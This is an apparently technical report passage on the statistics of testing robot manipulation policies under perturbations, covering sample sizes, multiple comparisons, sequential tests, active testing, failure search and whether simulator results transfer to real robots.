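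Pairs of perturbations with a shared cause should be tested first, because they will occur together more often than by chance. A technician who enters the wrong mounting angle after a repair may also have knocked the wrist camera. A tray pushed in carelessly may end up out of place and also bump the fixed camera's mount. Dim light and an unusually phrased instruction coincide mainly by accident, unless the evening shift phrases instructions differently.

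Every combined condition also needs its own fairness check. The arm may still reach every cup when the tray is moved 8 cm, and the whole tray may stay in view when the camera is turned 10 degrees, but both changes together may put some cups out of view.

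## Spending a limited number of trials

The packing station's panel now has 25 conditions: the nominal one, seven factors at three levels each, and three conditions that change all seven factors together. On a real arm, someone has to reset the scene before every episode. Liao and colleagues needed about a minute per episode, including the reset, for simple tabletop tasks. At that rate, even 20 episodes per condition would take the station's testers more than eight hours. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of hardware episodes behind a reported result at 20 to 30.

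### What a few episodes can show

Suppose the robot packs 13 of 20 cups with the fixed camera turned. The observed success rate is 65%. An exact binomial confidence interval for the true rate runs from L to U, which solve

$$P(X\ge 13\mid s=L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 13\mid s=U)=0.025$$

where X is the number of successes in 20 episodes and s is the true success rate. The solutions are 41% and 85%. Intervals constructed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. After 20 episodes, then, testers can't rule out that the policy fails on more than half of the cups, or that it packs five out of six.

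The interval narrows slowly as episodes are added. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give a rule of thumb for success rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 episodes. The interval extends about 1/√N on either side of the observed rate, where N is the number of episodes. A margin of 10 percentage points therefore takes 100 episodes, and 5 points takes 400.

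A panel compares conditions, which is harder because both success rates are uncertain. Write s₀ for the nominal rate, s₁ for the perturbed rate and s̄ for their average. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real drop. Each condition then needs about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar s(1-\bar s)}+0.84\sqrt{s_0(1-s_0)+s_1(1-s_1)}\right)^2}{(s_0-s_1)^2}$$

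episodes.

| Fall in success rate | Episodes per condition | Total for 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 50% | 15 | 375 |
| 95% to 75% | 49 | 1,225 |
| 95% to 85% | 141 | 3,525 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 | 10,875 |

Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small samples, needs nearly 60 episodes where the formula gives 49. Every comparison uses the nominal condition, so it makes sense to run that condition two or three times as often as the others. Even with such adjustments, a real-robot panel can find large drops but will miss most small ones. At one minute per episode, the second row of the table takes 20 hours and the last takes 181.

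Measuring rare failures takes many episodes, even without a comparison. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, the probability of n successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Testers therefore need about 300 episodes without a failure to state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one episode fails, they need 473 episodes in total. At the same confidence level, 20 episodes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

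### Matched starts and clustered episodes

Testers can learn more from the same number of episodes by running the same starting positions in both conditions. Some cups are harder to reach than others, and in matched pairs this difference largely cancels out. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the nominal episode succeeds, and c the share in which only the perturbed one does. The drop is b − c, and over n pairs the variance of its estimate is

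$$\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}$$

Suppose a perturbation lowers the success rate from 95% to 75%, where b is the share of pairs in which the policy succeeds only without the perturbation and c is the share in which it succeeds only with it. If the two outcomes in a pair were unrelated, b would be 23.75% and c would be 3.75%. If the perturbation only turns successes into failures, b is 20% and c is 0, and about 37 pairs are enough instead of 49. On a real station, tape marks on the tray are enough to repeat the positions.

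Matching also affects which differences are statistically reliable. Cui and colleagues compared the eleven factors in LIBERO-RIG on the same combinations of policy and task group. At level 3, average success under commands of the wrong strength differs by only 2.3 points from success under noise in the reported hand pose, but the difference is statistically reliable because it is similar in almost every combination. Average success differs by 19 points between turning the fixed camera and running the control loop at the wrong rate, yet that difference isn't statistically reliable. One policy, Cosmos Policy, collapses at that control rate while the others lose very little, so the average depends heavily on which policies the researchers included.

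Repeated episodes can also be worth less than their number suggests. If a policy can't grasp one kind of cup, 50 attempts at that cup give little more information than five. Statisticians call such related episodes a cluster. With m episodes in each cluster and a correlation ρ between the outcomes within it, n episodes are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose testers try seven cup positions seven times each, and ρ is 0.5. The 49 episodes are then worth about 12.

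In LIBERO-RIG, the eight fully tested policies succeeded in 76.7% of 168,000 episodes at level 3. Treating the episodes as independent gives an interval from 76.5% to 76.9%, but they come from only 40 tasks, ten in each group. Cui and colleagues therefore drew ten tasks at random from each group, with repeats allowed, kept all the episodes of each drawn task together, and recalculated the average. Over 5,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages ran from 74.2% to 78.9%, an interval about twelve times wider. The 168,000 episodes thus estimated the average only about as precisely as roughly 1,200 independent ones would have. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because ten tasks per group are few for this method and the researchers did not check how often it captures the true value.

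The packing station has one task, so its clusters are groupings such as sessions, batches of cups and camera settings. If a tester turns the camera 10 degrees to the left once and runs 49 episodes, the result describes that particular turn. Changing the direction between episodes, as LIBERO-RIG does, gives a better estimate for 10-degree turns in general. Similarly, in one of their hardware tests, Snyder and colleagues ran 50 episodes in each of two conditions, repeating ten starting arrangements five times each. Those 50 episodes are good evidence about the ten arrangements but weaker evidence about others.

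### Testing many conditions at once

Comparing each of the station's 24 perturbed conditions with the nominal one at the usual 5% level would produce 1.2 false alarms on average if no perturbation had any effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each comparison must then be significant at the 0.21% level, so detecting a fall from 95% to 75% takes 97 episodes per condition instead of 49.

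Holm's method gives the same protection but can detect more real differences. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the perturbation had no effect. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the first with 5%/24, the second with 5%/23 and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Cui and colleagues applied this method to all 55 pairs of their eleven factors, and 35 pairs remained distinguishable.

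For a decision about release, a missed weakness usually does more harm than a false alarm, which the testers can check, so it is reasonable to screen first and correct for multiple comparisons later. The station could run each perturbed condition ten times and retest every condition with two or more failures. This would flag 99% of conditions in which the policy succeeds half the time and 76% of those in which it succeeds three times in four, along with about two harmless conditions. If six conditions need retesting, the correction covers only those six, provided that the testers use new episodes for the retest. Each of the six, and the nominal condition, then needs 76 episodes. The total, including screening, is 772 episodes, compared with 2,425 for testing all 25 conditions with a full Bonferroni correction. However, the screening stage misses about a quarter of the 20-point drops, so a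 station that can't accept such drops should screen with more than ten episodes per condition.

Passing the screening doesn't prove a condition harmless, because ten episodes would often fail to reveal a real drop. That requires a non-inferiority test, in which testers choose the largest loss they would accept and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Cui and colleagues used such a test to show that success stays within 5% of nominal at LIBERO-RIG's first level but not at its second. The interval for the ratio of perturbed to nominal success ran from 0.978 to 0.984 at level 1 and lay wholly below 0.92 at level 2. The packing station has far too few episodes for such a test. If the policy truly succeeds 95% of the time in both conditions, ruling out a drop of 5 points with 80% power takes about 235 episodes per condition.

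### Stopping early

The policy might fail in nine of its first ten episodes with a turned camera, and running the other 39 would then be a waste. But testers who check the results after every episode and stop once the p-value falls below 5% will raise too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to push the p-value below the threshold. Checking five times at equal intervals raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Adding episodes after a disappointing result has the same effect. When Snyder and colleagues applied a standard fixed-size test after every episode in simulated data, its error rate exceeded the chosen limit.

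Sequential tests avoid the problem by allowing for repeated looks from the outset. One of the simplest comes from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, and is called N-SCORE. It works like a bet against the claim that the perturbation does no harm. Write r₀ for the nominal result and r₁ for the perturbed result in the nth pair of episodes, each between 0 and 1. The evidence starts at E₀ = 1 and changes by

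$$E_n=E_{n-1}\left(1+\xi_n\,(r_{0,n}-r_{1,n})\right)$$

where the stake ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier pairs. Testers stop and report a drop when E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the perturbation does no harm, the expected multiplier is at most 1, and a result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that E ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. Since this covers every possible stopping time, testers may look whenever they like and add episodes later.

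With a fixed stake of 0.5, the evidence is multiplied by 1.5 when only the nominal episode in a pair succeeds and halved when only the perturbed episode succeeds. The test can stop after eight pairs of the first kind if there are none of the second. If outcomes within a pair are independent, detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 50% takes about 18 pairs on average, and detecting a drop from 95% to 75% takes about 45. N-SCORE adjusts the stake as results come in, which usually shortens the test.

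STEP, a 2025 method by Snyder and colleagues, handles only success-or-failure outcomes and requires testers to set a maximum number of episodes in advance. A program then calculates, for every possible pair of success counts at every step, whether the testers should stop. It spreads the permitted false-alarm rate evenly over the steps. Setting a maximum lets the test reach a decision in fewer episodes when the policies' success rates are close. In a simulated block-stacking task, where one policy succeeded in 3% of episodes and the other in none, STEP reached a decision after 225 episodes per policy, while an older test without a maximum took 329.

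Two of their hardware comparisons are small panels, because they test one policy in two conditions. In the first, a policy had learned to clean up a spill with a white towel and a short blue mug. It succeeded in 80% of 50 episodes with those objects, and in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Sequential tests needed only 7 to 14 episodes per condition to confirm the drop. In the second, the policy Octo had to put a carrot on a plate, and the researchers raised the proportion of episodes with distracting objects from 20% to 40%. The success rate was 68% before and 59% after. No test reached a decision within 100 episodes per condition, and the researchers estimate that a reliable answer would have taken about 500.

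Scoring partial progress can also shorten a test. Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to an earlier comparison of two policies on five long tasks in simulation and five on a real robot, scoring each episode by the share of subtasks completed instead of success or failure. The simulated comparisons needed 598 episodes in total, compared with 1,280 for STEP using success or failure and 2,000 in the original fixed plan. The real-robot totals were 286, 376 and 500, respectively.

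A policy can earn a higher partial score while packing fewer cups, though. A policy that always lifts the cup but never packs it averages 0.5, while one that packs four cups in ten and otherwise stands still averages 0.4. The station's operator would prefer the second policy. Partial scores are a good way to detect quickly that a perturbation has an effect, but the release decision should still depend on cups packed.

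AnyRank combines early stopping with the correction for many comparisons. Badithela and colleagues designed it for ranking several policies, where the number of pairs grows quickly: three policies make three pairs, and ten make 45. Each pair receives a share of the permitted error rate. When the data settle pair i, its share α_i passes to the pairs still open according to weights w_ij:

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j+\alpha_i\,w_{ij}$$

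With three pairs and a 5% limit on the error rate, each pair might start with a 1.67% share. After the first decision, the other two have 2.5% each, and after the second, the last has the full 5%. In a fixed-size test, these equal shares reproduce Holm's method. AnyRank can also start with unequal shares based on a simulator's predictions. Pairs that look easy to separate start with more, so that the test settles them early and passes their shares to the remaining pairs. Testers must fix the starting shares before the first real episode, so that a wrong prediction slows the test but can't push the error rate above the limit. On two large collections of real results, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer hardware episodes than earlier methods with the same guarantee.

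### Using a simulator without trusting it

A simulator can run thousands of episodes overnight, but its success rate may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real episodes to measure the error and subtract it. Their method, SureSim, draws n + N situations at random and runs all of them in simulation. It then picks n of them at random for the real robot. If f_i is the simulated score in situation i and Y_i the real one, the estimate of real performance is

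$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose the simulated robot packs 82% of cups in 1,000 situations. In the 50 situations that testers also run on the real arm, the simulated robot packs 80% and the real arm packs 70%. The correction is −10 points, which lowers the estimate from 82% to 72%. If every simulated episode succeeded, the two simulated terms would cancel and leave the average of the real episodes. Simulator errors therefore don't bias the estimate, but they do affect how much the simulator helps.

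Once there are many simulated episodes, the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the correction. Its variance is Var(Y − f)/n, while the variance from real episodes alone is Var(Y)/n. With σ_Y and σ_f for the spread of the real and simulated scores and ρ for their correlation, the simulator helps only if

$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f<\sigma_Y^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \rho>\frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

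When both scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

The experiments are consistent with this. Each used 60 paired tests, and the team asked how many real tests alone would give an equally narrow interval.

| Policy and test | Correlation, real and simulated | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on a tomato, tested on about 120 objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, trained on 7 objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
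| The same π0, three of those positions | About −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include the fourth starting position, which was harder both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulator could predict that this position would be harder, but not which objects would fail in the other three. Similarly, a simulator may correlate well with reality across a whole panel because it correctly ranks a 10-degree camera turn as harder than a 2-degree turn, but still not help estimate the success rate within either condition.

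To obtain even these correlations, Badithela and colleagues gave the real and simulated policies the same random seed and averaged the simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around each real one. The formal guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiments, the extra situations came from a separate library of 3D objects, which the team filtered to resemble the real collection, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

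### Letting earlier results choose the next condition

Active testing uses the results so far to choose which condition to run next, instead of following a fixed list, as this report has assumed until now. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use it to choose among combinations of policies and tasks. Liao and colleagues keep one policy and one task and choose among physical conditions, which is closer to what a panel needs.

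The testers start by running 30 conditions picked at random. They then fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the score in every condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They calculate how informative each untested condition would be, run the most informative one, refit the model with the new result, and repeat until they have used up their trials.

The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions have similar scores. Similarity between conditions x and x′ is

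$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\left(-\sum_{i}\frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

where ℓ_i is the distance along factor i over which scores remain related. The model learns these distances from the data, and a short one means that the policy is sensitive to that factor. Let **y** hold the t scores so far, measured from the prior mean, **K** the similarities among the tested conditions, **k**(x) their similarities to a new condition x, and σ_n² the variance of the noise. The prediction and its variance are

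$$\mu_t(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

For example, the prior mean could be 70%, with σ = 20 points, σ_n = 10 points and ℓ = 10 degrees for camera angle. After a single score of 95% with the camera straight, the model predicts 86% at 5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 14 points. At 20 degrees it predicts 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points, about what it would predict without any trials.

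One rule for choosing the next condition is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It picks the condition whose result should reveal most about the surrogate's unknown parameters ω:

$$\alpha(x)=H[y\mid x,D]-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H[y\mid x,\omega]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and D is the data so far. The first term is the total uncertainty about the score y. The second is the part that would remain even if the parameters were known, such as the policy's own randomness, so more testing can't remove it. For a Gaussian process with constant noise, the formula reduces to ½ log(1 + σ_t²(x)/σ_n²), so the rule picks the condition with the most uncertain prediction. In the example, it would choose 20 degrees over 5.

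Liao and colleagues compared active and random testing by replaying each, with a budget of 100 trials, on the recorded scores of their 2,331 real episodes. These episodes cover every reachable combination of the three factors in each of the three tasks. Active testing typically matched random testing's lowest root-mean-square error in predicted scores with 20 to 40 fewer trials. It needed 50 to 65 fewer on a measure that also accounts for how realistic the predicted uncertainty is. Its results also varied less from run to run, which matters because a real tester runs the procedure only once.

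Some of this gain may come from the surrogate model rather than the choice of conditions, because the best combination paired BALD with an ensemble of neural networks, while random testing always used a Gaussian process. Random testing was also a strong baseline. Most of the active variants matched or beat it, but some did worse.

Replaying recorded results also leaves out some difficulties of real testing. Each condition had only one recorded episode, which the replay could use once. One episode is enough if the policy does nearly the same thing every time, as the researchers observed for theirs. If a policy succeeds half the time in some condition, one episode can't show that, and an active tester would need to repeat the condition. Graded scores help too, since a plain success or failure carries less information and fits a Gaussian process poorly. The smoothness assumption suits object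 positions on a grid better than reworded instructions, where adding a single word may affect the policy more than a complete paraphrase.

In a replay, moving the camera also takes no effort. In the real set-up, neighbouring camera positions were about 2.5 feet apart, and if an algorithm required a new camera position and table height after every episode, making those changes would soon take up the time it saved. The 2025 method of Anwar and colleagues considers the effort of each change when choosing the next trial. In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) measured effort as the distance in metres that someone would have to move blocks between episodes of a simulated pushing task. They drew a random scene and made small, low-effort changes to it before drawing the next. For limited effort, this estimated overall performance better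 than issuing new instructions and resetting the scene only when an instruction was impossible. Changing only the instruction gave an estimate that was too low, so low-effort trials can mislead if they are all of one kind. They also form clusters, because they share a scene. The packing station could compromise by leaving the camera at each angle for ten episodes at a time and returning to that angle on another day.

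### Searching for failures

Liao and colleagues use active testing to map a policy's performance across all conditions. Once the map shows that the policy always fails when the camera is turned 20 degrees, the method moves on to conditions where the outcome is still uncertain. A tester who wants to find failures would keep testing in that region, looking for smaller or more ordinary changes that also make the policy fail. Both approaches need a model of where the policy is likely to fail.

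Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, search for failures of a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track. A neural network steers it from camera images. The search looks for patterns of noise, up to ten small circles covering less than 10% of the image, that make the robot leave the track. It has four steps:

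1. Group 16,048 recorded images by appearance and by how the robot was moving, and take one image from each of the 51 groups.
2. Calculate which parts of these images most influence the steering, using a method called integrated gradients, and add the results into one map.
3. Start with a pattern of circles and repeatedly add, remove, move or resize one, favouring the influential parts of the image. Keep a pattern only if no other pattern changes the steering at least as much with as few altered pixels.
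4. After 1,000 rounds, run each surviving pattern in a simulator and record whether the robot leaves the track.

The third step measures only how far the steering output changes on still images, without running the robot. This takes much less effort but is only a rough guide, because the robot can often recover from a brief steering error.

In the median run of the guided search, 70.0% of the surviving patterns made the robot leave the track. An unguided search, which placed circles at random and selected the best patterns only at the end, reached 53.85%. Most of the gain seems to come from the map of influential regions. A version that kept good patterns during the search but placed the circles at random reached 57.5%, which was not significantly better than the unguided search. A version that optimised each pattern for a single image reached only 50.0%. The guided search took about 99 minutes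 per run on a laptop and the unguided one about 63.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for the robot. Sohail and colleagues tested the same steering network each time, and the figure ranged from 50% to 70% depending on the search method. The denominator contains only patterns that survived because they disturbed the steering. To estimate how often the robot will fail in use, testers need to know how often it meets each condition. If p(c) is that frequency, the overall failure rate is

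$$F=\sum_{c}p(c)\,\bigl(1-s(c)\bigr)$$

Testers can sample difficult conditions more often than they occur and still estimate F, as long as they know the probability q(c) of picking each condition. They then weight every observed failure by p(c)/q(c). An evolutionary search provides no such probability, because each pattern depends on the ones that survived before it, and the search never tries most conditions. For the same reason, a search that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate, whereas 300 randomly drawn episodes without a failure do.

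A search may also find a pattern that the robot will never encounter. Small circles of noise, for example, at best resemble drops of water on a lens. A failure found this way counts as brittleness only if the pattern passes the same checks as any other condition in the panel, including whether there is any reason to expect it from the site survey.

Suppose a search at the packing station finds that the arm misses cups when the camera has turned 6 degrees and the tray has also slipped 5 cm. The testers add this condition to the panel and run 50 new episodes. The robot packs the cup in 20 of them, a failure rate of 60%. According to the survey's records, both changes occur together in 2% of working hours, so the combination accounts for about 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 failures per cup, or 1.2 per 100. The operator can compare this with the policy's five failures per 100 cups in the nominal condition.

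## Running the panel in a simulator, and whether its verdicts hold on the robot

Most published panels run in a simulator, a program that uses physical equations to calculate how the arm and objects move, then draws the camera images. The results help an operator only if the same changes also break the policy on the real robot. Published comparisons suggest that a failure in simulation can usually be trusted, but a success is much weaker evidence.

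### Three kinds of agreement

A simulator can agree with the real robot on success rates, on the ranking of several policies, or on the ranking of several perturbations for one policy. Someone choosing between policies needs the policy ranking to be right, but a panel depends on the perturbation ranking because it has to get the policy's sensitivity profile right.

A simulator can rank a policy's weaknesses correctly even if its success rates are wrong, and matching the robot's nominal rates doesn't guarantee that it will expose every weakness. Policy A at the packing station packs 95% of cups in the nominal condition, 50% with the fixed camera turned, 80% in dimmer light and 90% with delayed commands. Suppose a simulator gives 70%, 30%, 60% and 66%. Every figure is 20 to 25 points too low, but a technician who relied on them would still correctly fix the camera mount first. Another simulator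 might match the nominal rates of both policies exactly but carry out every command immediately, so it would never show that Policy B fails when commands arrive late.

The usual measure for rankings is the Spearman correlation. If d_i is the difference between policy i's rank in simulation and its rank on the robot, and there are N policies without ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

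A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The measure ignores how much a mistake costs, though. Confusing two policies that succeed 70% and 69% of the time hardly matters to a buyer, but confusing policies at 70% and 40% does. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) therefore weights each mistake by the real difference. With R_i for the real success rate of policy i,

$$V_{ij}=\begin{cases}|R_i-R_j| & \text{if the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}$$

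The MMRV takes the worst mistake involving each policy and averages these over the policies, so lower is better.

For perturbations, the normalised sensitivity score compares one policy's success rates S_d under the different factors d:

$$I_d=\frac{\max_{d'}S_{d'}-S_d}{\max_{d'}S_{d'}-\min_{d'}S_{d'}}$$

The least harmful factor gets a score of 0 and the most harmful gets 1. Policy A also succeeds 92% of the time with a reworded instruction, so its real scores are 1 for the camera, 0.29 for light, 0.05 for delay and 0 for rewording. If the simulator gives 68% for rewording, its scores are 1, 0.21, 0.05 and 0. These are close to the real scores, even though all the simulator's success rates are wrong.

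The score doesn't measure the size of the drops, since a policy whose success ranges only from 90% to 92% also gets a 0 and a 1. Averaging it over policies can also mislead. Policy A scores 1 for camera and 0.05 for delay, while Policy B scores 0.04 and 1. Both factors then average about 0.52, though neither policy scores near that on either factor.

### Five policies in three simulators and on a real arm

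*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applies these measures to five VLA models: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks on a real arm and built or selected matching tasks in three simulated benchmarks, REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER. They changed the scene's appearance (blur, contrast and lighting), the layout of the objects or the wording of the instruction, or replaced the object with an unfamiliar one. They ran 20 simulated and 5 real episodes for each combination of policy, task and kind of change. In total, they ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes.

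In this table, the last four columns give the normalised sensitivity, averaged over the policies.

| | Mean Spearman correlation | Mean MMRV | Appearance | Wording | Layout | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | – | – | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | – |

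REALM ranked all four kinds of change in the same order of harm as the real robot, though it overestimated the relative harm from rewording by about a factor of two. In VLA-Arena, layout changes did the most harm, but on the real robot, new objects did. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have recorded demonstrations with more object positions and neglected new objects. SIMPLER reversed the order of appearance and wording changes, and it has no test with new objects.

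Agreement also varied by type of perturbation within a single benchmark. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real-world tests when the instruction changed (a Spearman correlation of 1), but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the appearance changed (a correlation of 0).

The main weakness is that each cell has only five real episodes. A policy with a true success rate of 50% will succeed in at most one or at least four of the five in 37.5% of cells. Averaging over the nine tasks gives about 45 real episodes for each policy and kind of change, but two policies with true success rates of 55% and 45% would still be ranked in the wrong order about one time in seven. Some of the simulators' apparent mistakes are therefore probably mistakes in the real ranking. With layout changes, for example, REALM's only error was to swap π0 and GR00T N1.7. Its MMRV of 0.008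 implies that their real success rates differed by about 2 points, roughly one episode in 45. A simulator can also score well by chance, since a random order of five policies reaches a correlation of 0.70 or more 12% of the time.

The finding about new objects is firmer. Average sensitivity to new objects was 1.00 both in REALM and on the real arm, which is possible only if they were the most harmful change for every policy. But the five policies had such similar weaknesses that the study could not test whether REALM would distinguish a policy like A from one like B. The study also provides no evidence about turned cameras or latent faults, which were among the most harmful perturbations in LIBERO-RIG.

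The researchers attribute REALM's advantage to its greater realism. To rule out the objects as the explanation, they took the task with the poorest agreement between simulators, putting a banana in a box, and replaced the banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. This evidence is thin because it comes from one task in one simulator and doesn't separate the effect of realistic images from that of realistic physics or control. The researchers had also changed REALM's layout test to move the object that the robot had to handle, whereas the original moved or changed only the surrounding objects. The good agreement on layout therefore applies to their version of REALM.

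### A little training in the simulator

A policy that learned from real images may fail in a simulator only because the rendered images look unfamiliar. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the five policies on a few demonstrations recorded in REALM and repeated the comparison. The mean Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88, the MMRV halved to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivity scores fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

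The researchers tried extra training with 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task, and 10 gave the best agreement between the simulator and the robot. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but its sensitivity scores matched the real ones less closely than before any extra training. The researchers suspect that the policies had overfitted to the simple simulated tasks and reacted less to changes such as new wording.

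The correlation between simulated and real sensitivity scores also rose, from 0.875 to 0.970. The starting value is high partly because the scoring always gives one of each policy's four factors a 0 and another a 1. A simulator that assigned those two scores to the right factors and drew the other two at random would reach a correlation of about 0.75.

Extra training also creates a problem for a panel, because the copy in the simulator is no longer the policy that will run at the station. Some of the π models even became worse at stacking a cube. If testers choose the amount of training that makes the simulator results best match their real ones, the match will look better than it would on new tests. They should choose the amount using some factors and check the agreement on others.

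### What a simulated success is worth

Sohail and colleagues checked individual failures instead of rankings. They selected 60 of the noise patterns that their search had found for a wheeled robot, 30 that made the simulated robot leave its track and 30 that did not. They ran each pattern once on the real robot and compared the outcome with each of two simulated runs, for a total of 120 comparisons.

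| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happened on the real robot, 58 of 61, or 0.95. Recall is the share of real failures that the simulator predicted, 58 of 86, or 0.67. The simulator also gave some indication of severity. Among the 27 patterns that caused failures in both settings, those that made the simulated robot fail sooner also tended to make the real one fail sooner (correlation 0.617). The paper's very small p-value is consistent with a sample size of 58 simulated runs rather than 27 patterns. With 27, the correlation is still significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.31 to 0.81.

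Simulated successes were far less reliable. The real robot left the track in 28 (47%) of the 59 comparisons where the simulated robot stayed on it. Differences between the tracks may explain part of this. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so the same steering error left less room to recover.

The recall also depends on how Sohail and colleagues chose the patterns. They took equal numbers of simulated failures and successes, but in the median run of their search, about 70% of patterns had failed in simulation. If that share holds for all 600 patterns, the same results imply an overall recall of about 0.82. In a panel of mostly mild changes, recall could be much lower than 0.67.

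Suppose, then, that a simulator has a recall of two thirds and that all 24 perturbed conditions at the packing station pass in it. Write q for the share of conditions that really do break the policy, R for the recall, and F for the share of harmless conditions that fail in simulation (3 of 34, or 9%, for the wheeled robot). The probability that a condition is harmful even though it passed is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{q(1-R)}{q(1-R)+(1-q)(1-F)}$$

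| Share of conditions harmful before testing | Chance that a passed condition is harmful | Expected harmful conditions among 24 that passed | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 25% | 11% | 2.6 | 93% |
| 50% | 26% | 6.3 | Over 99% |

Passing in simulation makes each condition less likely to be harmful, but the panel probably still contains at least one that is. If a quarter of the conditions are harmful to begin with, the expected number of harmful ones falls from six to between two and three.

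The table optimistically assumes that the simulator misses each failure independently. If cups never slip from the simulated gripper, the simulator will miss every failure that begins with a slip. When a policy passes all 24 conditions, the testers should therefore suspect that the simulator leaves out whatever causes its failures. They also have to measure recall on their own arm rather than borrow the figure from a wheeled robot disturbed by noise patterns.

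### Why some rankings transfer and others change

Other comparisons report almost perfect agreement. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated success at picking up objects with 752 real picking tests from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories evaluate policies on real robots. The Spearman (rank) correlation was 0.98, and the Pearson correlation was 0.96. Correlations for opening and closing tasks were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real episodes. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) found exactly the same order of four policies in its simulator as in RoboArena. The Pearson correlation was only 0.68, but a straight-line relationship was unlikely because one scale was a success rate and the other was a rating based on comparisons between policies.

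Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, found much less agreement between simulation and real robots. They tested ten policies on the benchmark's simulated tasks and on 18 real tasks with three kinds of two-armed robot. π0.5 came first in both settings, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on the real robots, and X-VLA fell from second to fifth. The published average scores for the two settings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.58.

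These results are compatible because the comparisons differ in several ways. Kim and colleagues compared picking in simulation with picking on the real robot, whereas the real tasks in RoboDojo deliberately differ from the simulated ones. InternVLA-A1 succeeded in 13 of 180 real attempts, and all 13 successes came from three tasks: stacking bowls, standing up bottles and storing something in a safe. A different choice of tasks could easily have moved it down the ranking.

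RoboDojo also trains separate copies of each policy, one on simulated demonstrations and others on real-robot demonstrations. Its two rankings therefore depend on how well each design learns from the two sets of data, as well as on how realistic the simulator is. The policies in RoboLab were all trained on real data, and Yang and colleagues ran them in the simulator without further training.

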